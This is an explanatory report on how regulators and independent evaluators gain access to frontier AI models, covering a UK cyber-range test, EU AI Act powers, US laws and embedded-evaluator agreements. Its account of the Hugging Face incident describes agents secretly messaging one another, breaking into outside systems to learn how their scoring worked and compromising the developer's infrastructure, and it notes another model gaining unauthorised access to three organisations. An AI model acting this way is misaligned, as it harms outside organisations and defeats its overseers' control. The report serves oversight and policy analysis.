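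In this incident, the danger came from the model being tested, and the evaluator was a well-resourced government body with no wish to misuse it. Discussions of deep access mostly focus on what an evaluator might leak or steal, but vetting and confidentiality agreements would not have prevented what happened. A developer therefore has good reason to ask how an evaluator will isolate a model before handing over a version without safeguards. The public has the same reason to ask how the developer isolates the model during its own tests.

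Few other national institutes have documented access to closed models. Singapore's institute took part in the 2026 enclave trial with Google's Gemini. UK AISI also has a partnership with Australia's institute, but the partnership announcement describes cooperation on evaluation methods and shared research findings, neither of which requires access to an unreleased model.

### The December 2026 cyber test

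UK AISI used its access to test three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks and defence), and published the results on December 1, 2026. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted weakness for models to find.

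The table gives the results from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The costs are estimates for model usage.

| Model | Runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

No human helped the models. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

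Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack on a company using the public product. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). No security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a mistake in the set-up also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

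Under those conditions, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is probably above 78 per cent, because a model with that rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in 12 independent runs out of 12 (0.78^12 is roughly 0.05). To find out how much the mistake in the set-up helped, the institute would have to correct it and repeat the test, since more runs with the same set-up would not show this.

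With the safeguards off, the institute could measure how much help someone could get from the model if they bypassed the safeguards or stole the weights. The test did not measure how hard it would be to do either.

Generous usage limits mattered as well. GPT-6 Astra's completed runs took a median of 42.6 hours. A tester limited to one day per run would have recorded most of them as failures and might have concluded that the range was too hard for the model. The institute has found elsewhere that raising the computing limit changes the capabilities it measures, so an access agreement that grants a helpful version of a model but limits its use can still produce a misleadingly reassuring result.

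The test of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from November 10 to 13, before OpenAI released the model. The institute must have run several of the twelve runs at once, since their median length was 15.4 hours and they would be hard to fit into four days one after another. The short test partly answers the complaint that serious testing always takes weeks, but building the range beforehand took five months. An evaluator who had to design the test after receiving the model could not have finished in four days.

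The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. This confirmation is useful because the institute doesn't sell the models. But agreement is easier for a company to accept than contradiction, and the test doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had rated the models lower and the institute had disagreed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of the test, and the public saw the institute's results roughly two weeks after the release.

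The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the findings by telling organisations to reassess their defences. Readers could judge the warning for themselves because UK AISI had published the number of runs, the costs, the conditions and its own mistake. They cannot do this with results from the classified American benchmark. All three models in the December report came from OpenAI. The institute expects to test frontier models from other developers if they agree.

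## What access can regulators demand by law?

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to make developers open their models for examination and to fine those that refuse. The power comes from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and the Commission exercises it through its AI Office. No American regulator has an equivalent power. Federal testers depend on developers' consent, and state laws mostly make developers publish documents and report incidents.

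The Act treats general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately from AI systems built for particular uses. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect in August, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

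| Provision | What it allows | Main condition | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Requests for documents and information | The Commission needs them to assess compliance | In force, and in use since August |
| Article 92 | Evaluation of a model, with access to it | The information obtained was insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | In force, with no announced use |
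| Article 74 | Access to the documents, data and sometimes source code of high-risk systems | The authority needs them for its work | Most of the rules it would enforce start in December 2027 or later |
| Article 101 | Fines on developers of general-purpose models | The breach was intentional or negligent | In force, with no announced fine |

### Documents first, then the model

Under Article 91 of the Act (European Commission's consolidated text), the Commission can request the technical documents that developers are required to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. This is outside-the-box access, and the developer chooses which records answer the request.

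Article 92, in the same European Commission text, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the documents were not enough to assess compliance. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access through an API, "further appropriate technical means and tools", or source code.

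That wording left open whether the Commission could see a model's weights. Source code describes how to build and run a neural network, but the weights largely determine what it does. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settled the question in July. The access it lists covers weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. This access may match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also set minimum connection speeds, which would prevent a developer from providing access too slow for serious testing.

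The law as written allows more access than AL3, the highest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose. But the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a developer could object if the Commission asked for model weights only to check a refusal rate.

The Commission may also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. This keeps test questions out of training data, but it also means the developer can't spot a stolen login or misuse of a helpful-only model. The Commission would have to monitor its own evaluators instead.

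The AI Office may not have many staff who specialise in AI safety. Before its enforcement powers began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission can appoint outside experts, either from the scientific panel or through an open call. When judging an expert's independence, the regulation requires the Commission to consider whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months, but such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify them. Automatic disqualification could exclude many of the most experienced people, since organisations such as METR and Apollo Research gained their experience by working with developers.

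### The penalty for refusing

A developer that refuses access under Article 92 commits an offence even if its model breaks no other rule. Article 101, also in the European Commission's text, allows a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. These safeguards take time, and a fine does not itself give the Commission access to the model. In urgent cases, if the Commission finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage, it may order temporary measures, including keeping a model off the European market, before it opens formal proceedings. Under the American executive order of June 2026, officials cannot stop a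 release.

### How the Commission has used its powers

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. Mätzler's firm represents developers in dealings with the office. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions.

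Early reports differ on which companies received which questions. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) counted more than 30 companies and described questions about both safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, applies that number to the copyright requests and reports that only some developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions. The safety questions covered protection against model theft, monitoring after release, and how much access developers give external evaluators.

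The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about two incidents that summer: OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies on December 6 and that formal investigations could open that month.

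The Commission can evaluate a model under Article 92 on two grounds, one of which is insufficient information, so it may soon be able to demand access. It had not announced any such demand by early December. Nobody yet knows how a developer would respond to a request for weights, or whether the AI Office could hold them safely.

### Does the right begin only after release?

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The dispute matters for access because the models involved were being tested.

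Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, sets out the argument that the EU AI Act does not cover unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. It also defines a "provider", its word for a developer, as someone who places a model on the market. If an unreleased model falls outside the definition, its developer does not yet have to evaluate it, secure it or report serious incidents under the Act.

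Article 55 can be read as support for the view that the law covers incidents before a model's release. It requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use, and that duty would mean little if the law ignored everything before launch. A developer could reply that the article applies only to models that are eventually released, and that an experimental model might never be. Whether the law covers an incident may therefore depend on whether the model involved was an early version of a product.

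If the narrower reading is correct, the Commission could compel access to a model only once it was on the market. CAISI and UK AISI, by contrast, have often tested models before release with the developer's consent. The Commission could still learn a good deal about how a developer tests its models by examining one already on the market.

### High-risk systems and a bank's regulator

The rules for high-risk systems give national authorities a different kind of access. Under Article 74, in the European Commission's text, the financial supervisor normally enforces the Act for AI that a bank uses in its financial services. To check whether a bank's lending system treats applicants fairly, for example, the supervisor can demand full access to the system's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it.

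To get source code, the supervisor must show that it needs the code to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and that tests and audits based on the documents and data have failed or proved insufficient. Article 74 does not mention weights. This omission matters less when the supervisor is checking fairness than when it suspects tampering.

The bank may have built its system on another company's model and know little about how that company trained it. Under the European Commission's current text of Article 75, a supervisor that cannot get this information can ask the AI Office to enforce access to it. The office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. This procedure does not give the supervisor a right to examine the model itself.

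The July amendment put the AI Office in charge of supervising most systems that a developer builds on its own model. Under *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over these systems. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that it can now carry out on-site inspections. Financial supervisors still oversee most of banks' own systems.

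Most of this has little practical effect yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date when requirements start to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in employment and essential services. The date for AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts, is August 2, 2028. Until the requirements for a lending system apply, a supervisor can't demand its source code to check whether it meets them.

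### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those that do not sign have to show compliance some other way. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

The Code adds a role for evaluators outside the Commission. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. The two main exceptions are when a model is at least as safe as one already assessed and when the developer has searched early and found nobody suitable. The Code mentions giving evaluators access to activations, gradients, output scores and the model version with the fewest safeguards, but only "as appropriate".

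The dispute over those words arises because the Code doesn't say which tools each kind of test requires, and it lets developers weigh an evaluator's needs against the model's security. A developer can therefore argue that black-box access to a helpful-only model is appropriate, while the evaluator argues that nobody can estimate the worst case without fine-tuning. Regulators don't have to adopt Charnock and colleagues' view that AL1 is the minimum.

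An evaluator could cite the Commission's implementing regulation, which also uses the word "appropriate" and includes weights and employee-level access among the possible forms of access. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, but the regulation covers only evaluations by the Commission and the experts it appoints. An evaluator hired by a developer has no enforceable right to access. The AI Office's question about external evaluators' access could eventually lead to a firmer standard if the office publishes how much access it considers too little.

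### State laws in the United States

Neither of the two best-known American state AI laws lets an official inspect a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report that covers, among other things, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

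New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department examines banks and insurers, but the act does not give the new office comparable powers to examine models.

Both laws give officials an account written by the company. If a developer reports that its tests found no dangerous ability, the state can punish a false statement but has no right under these laws to repeat the tests. The attorneys general can use their general powers to demand documents, usually once they suspect a breach.

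Illinois has gone a little further, with a law that, according to Huxiu, covers the development of models as well as their release. Huxiu describes the yearly third-party audits as an indirect check on what happens during training. An auditor can see more than a published report contains, but the state still doesn't see the model directly.

### Proposals in Congress

The most developed US federal proposal, the House's bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), would also rely on auditors. It covers the development and deployment of frontier AI. According to a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors, the bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports, register developers, and license and oversee outside auditors called independent verification organisations.

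Licensing would let the government discipline an auditor that was too lenient. But the value of an audit would probably depend heavily on the licensing and oversight rules, which the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write. For example, a licence would be of limited use to an auditor who was allowed to read policies but not run the model.

The bill would also create emergency powers. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, breaking an emergency order would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would carry up to 10 years in prison. The bill would define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of a model causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident.

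The bill is far from being law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction and referral to two House committees on July 23, 2026, but no vote. The sponsors present it as a single national standard, which developers facing several state laws may welcome.

Proposals for compulsory government testing have not succeeded either. The Senate blocked a mandatory-review bill on September 29, 2026. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes one proposal for such a review, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Developers would have to submit any system above a threshold of computing power to a Department of Energy programme for testing before release. This would give the government earlier access than the AI Act clearly does, although computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

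### The Federal Trade Commission

American regulators can already compel evidence under laws that aren't specific to AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

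The FTC's investigative demands can uncover things that a model test would miss, such as emails showing that engineers knew an advertised safeguard did not work. But the FTC generally investigates past conduct to determine whether a company misled or unfairly harmed people. It could struggle to build a case against a company that released a dangerous model but described it honestly. If a company resists a demand, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce it. The demands were also designed to obtain records and testimony, so they are poorly suited to weeks of testing on a developer's servers.

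### Bank examiners as a model

American bank examiners have much broader access than any AI regulator. Examiners of national banks can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Federal law generally requires a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller, healthy banks. The largest banks have examiners assigned to them permanently. Regulators can also examine some outside companies that perform services for banks.

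Bank examiners must keep what they learn confidential, and senior examiners must generally wait a year before taking a job at a bank they oversaw. Banks that resist examination can face orders and fines, and can eventually lose the right to operate.

An AI regulator modelled on bank supervision could examine a company without waiting for an incident and follow its decisions from one model to the next. This would be closer to the continuing audits that Brundage and colleagues propose than to a short test before release.

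The comparison with bank examination fails first because AI regulators have less leverage. A bank needs a charter or licence to do business, but a developer doesn't need one to train a model. Bank examiners can also compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, using accounting rules and a long record of past failures, while AI examiners have no agreed threshold for how much dangerous ability is too much. Access to AI models is also riskier, because leaked weights could do more lasting harm than a leaked loan file. Bank examination findings are secret, and if AI findings were too, people outside the regulator would have little idea whether the examiners were any good.

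### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, vets the researcher and tells the company to provide the data. This avoids one of the main weaknesses of voluntary access to AI models, which is that the company chooses who studies it.

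To qualify, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The project must study systemic risks in the EU or the measures taken against them, and the researchers must publish their results free of charge. The company can object that access would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but must then propose another way to provide suitable data. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

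The vetting process would work fairly well for AI. A public body could approve an evaluator and a set of questions, and the developer could suggest an enclave or supervised visit instead of refusing outright. Article 40 also avoids making a regulator's staff do all the research.

Access to a model differs from access to platform data, however. Platform data might show how a harmful video spread, and the main dangers of sharing it are to users' privacy and the company's secrets, whereas access to a helpful-only model also lets the researcher use the model. Researchers can study platform records for months after the events, but an evaluation meant to affect a release must finish within weeks. The duty to publish would also need an exception, because a full account of how a model helped design a pathogen could help someone repeat the work.

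## What can independent evaluators working inside AI companies see and publish?

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI developer but is independent of it, and has access to some of its internal systems and staff. Evaluators usually have no legal right to this access, so what they can see and publish depends on what the developer agrees to. These terms are unusually well documented for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in the summer of 2026.

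### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were mistakenly impossible to solve. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs these events from the agents' messages and reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

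The evaluators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, which brought the total to six days. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit OpenAI gave them more, for a total of about 1,300, all with the agents' raw chain of thought. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

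The two sides had agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Anyone who wants to know whether the behaviour could happen again would also need answers to the excluded questions.

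The review also covered a short period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave it as July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues say that it formally began on June 26, but nearly all their transcripts date from July 7 or later. They could not investigate the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13.

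About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and told the researchers that its own staff could not use it either. The researchers could therefore read what the model had done, but could not run it again with different instructions to see what would have stopped it.

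OpenAI had the right to redact the published report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published one, so the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The researchers say that, apart from the redactions they flagged, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

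Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong criticised these terms. One objected to calling the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the same researchers next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the researchers return for more data. Both are right, since OpenAI's cooperation made the report much better, but OpenAI could have ended that cooperation at any time.

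### The pledges of September 2026

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI soon promised outsiders much more access. Nolan (2026) reported on September 12, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed to permanent access for outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman as promising "employee-like access" to internal systems.

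Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why an evaluator would want to work inside a company. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Developers may also use a model internally long before they sell it. Some of the risk depends on whether the company monitors its agents and what it does when something looks wrong, which an outsider cannot learn by querying the model.

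On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, which sets five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation:

1. **Independence.** Developers do not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment depends on its findings. The evaluator has full editorial control.
2. **Several viewpoints.** Each developer takes in several organisations, covering a range of risks, and lets them publish their disagreements.
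3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can speak freely to the company's board. They can publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, which may protect only intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** A developer cannot punish an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, and the evaluator's funding continues regardless.
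5. **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

The letter gives AEF-1 as an example of how to put such conditions into formal terms, and calls for someone to enforce them.

OpenAI published its own terms four days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the terms listed four areas for testing and seven principles. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them.

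The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Companies that signed it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This pledge is weaker than what Amodei and Altman had offered, because a developer could keep it without giving anyone the same access as an employee. As of early December, neither of the accord's two deadlines, December 31 and January 31, had passed.

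### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced that it would host staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their work mostly concerns alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

| Evaluator | What it will assess | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, and some researchers |
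| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing models' internals | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

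In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and learns from the scores it receives. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. It has also agreed in outline to assess OpenAI's monitoring.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has agreed to only six weeks, starting in early December, and will still be working when the accord's first deadline passes. The two sides plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

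Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

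OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information" from its report. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will study at least one of them. The committee will get the full report.

Apollo Research has different terms, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

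The terms are stricter for anything Apollo learns by talking to staff. Apollo cannot publish such information unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find a record of this or get OpenAI's confirmation before publishing it. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish damaging information from its staff.

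Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees, but that does not help an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing.

### Do the agreements keep the promise?

They fall well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Ordinary employees can talk to colleagues and read the company's internal Slack messages without asking, but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the Slack messages.

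OpenAI responds that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use. This may well be true, and Apollo's access to training records goes far beyond anything in an ordinary pre-release test. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because of this access, but calls them a retreat from Altman's commitment. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling the White House accord, which is plausible.

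The Forum's five conditions are a fairer test than the pledge because they tie access to each evaluation's purpose, and no single employee sees everything either.

**Independence.** Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. METR also refused payment for the Hugging Face investigation. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings are also mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. Such work could be very useful to OpenAI without giving the public much of a check on the company. OpenAI's protocols do cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

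The four organisations use different methods, which goes a good way towards meeting the condition of **several viewpoints**. But they all work on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. This first phase does not cover, for example, the risk that a model helps someone with biological weapons, which the Forum would presumably count among the priority risks.

**Transparency.** Transluce can take its concerns and its full report to the oversight committee, as the Forum asks, but its rights to publish are weaker than those the Forum asks for. The Forum allows redaction for a short list of reasons, while OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal models, a restriction that isn't in the Forum's letter.

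**Protection from retaliation.** The terms Transluce has published include a route for appeals, but they don't promise that OpenAI will refrain from suing Transluce or will invite it back after a critical report. Transluce doesn't depend on OpenAI's fees, so OpenAI can't punish it by withholding them. OpenAI could still decline to go ahead with the larger assessment in 2027.

The agreements come closest to the Forum's standard on access to documents and models. OpenAI has agreed to give Transluce a selection of what its own alignment testers use, but the standard requires all of it. The rules for Apollo's conversations with staff clearly fail the test of "candid and direct one-on-one communication".

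### What Anthropic and other developers have done

Anthropic had already said on October 15 that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access", and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators can examine this material and publish their conclusions about it.

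METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so its staff already knew the company. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research appeared in November and led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. The assessment shows that a developer's evaluator can publish findings that make the developer's work look more alarming.

The choice of Accenture raises more doubts. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the partnership, testing models and their safeguards. Unlike most research groups, Accenture knows how large businesses use AI. But it also has money at stake in Claude's reputation, because in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership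 to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate customers.

Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size can probably meet these criteria, but it would struggle to meet the Forum's condition, which rules out other significant commercial business with a developer. The difference matters because few research non-profits can supply hundreds of staff, and most firms that could will want AI companies as partners or customers.

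By early December, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were not publicly known to have agreements like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, although the Forum's letter cites posts by their leaders, Demis Hassabis, Satya Nadella and Elon Musk, among the calls for embedding outside organisations. Google DeepMind took part in the 2026 enclave trial, but the trial did not let evaluators see the company's decisions or models in training.

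### The dispute over publication

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI called for "editorial independence". But two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) said that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

The companies feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators would take what they had learned to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That bar cannot have become a general rule for organisations, since METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI by November. It could still apply to individual staff, which would be easier to justify.

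These fears are reasonable. An embedded evaluator may learn how a company trains its models, which would help a competitor far more than knowing the width of a model's final layer. The companies also have few precedents to guide them. A third person told Reuters that information a company considers secret can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

In the Hugging Face report, for example, OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained the model behind most of the attack. That context might have helped a competitor, but it might also have helped outsiders understand why the model was so persistent. A redaction rule that protects all training methods will therefore tend to hide the causes of misbehaviour but not the misbehaviour itself.

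Evaluators have responded by negotiating the right to disclose the restrictions placed on them, which Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency". If OpenAI removes the evidence for a conclusion, Apollo can say so. Readers then know to trust the conclusion less, or only as much as they trust Apollo. This is better than silence, but a company willing to look secretive can still withhold the evidence.

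The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to defend. An internal model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and Wijk and colleagues could publish a good deal about its behaviour, but Transluce could not publish comparable findings under the terms of its pilot. Apollo argues that evaluators should be embedded because serious risks can arise before a release, so the ban keeps from the public some of the findings that embedded evaluators are best placed to produce. OpenAI could protect its secrets by withholding only a model's name, design and exact scores.

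Delaying publication is easier to accept when an evaluator has found a way past a safeguard, because the company needs time to fix the safeguard. The Forum's letter allows time-limited redaction for such reasons. The limit has to be a fixed date, since otherwise a company could postpone publication indefinitely by leaving the problem unfixed.

### Is access the same as evidence?

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has objected that access is not evidence. An evaluator can spend months in a developer's office and learn little if the company chooses which records the evaluator sees, or if nobody has a good way to test the claim in question. A developer can also point to the evaluator's presence as a sign of safety before there are any findings.

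The Hugging Face investigation partly addresses this. The researchers reported the limitations of the first set of transcripts to OpenAI and obtained the larger set. To check how complete their data was, they then took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. They could not have made this estimate if OpenAI had shown them only a presentation of its own findings.

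But the investigation also supports the objection. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each of the 1,300 had only one million, a person reading eight hours a day at an ordinary pace would need more than 8,000 days to finish them. The researchers had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

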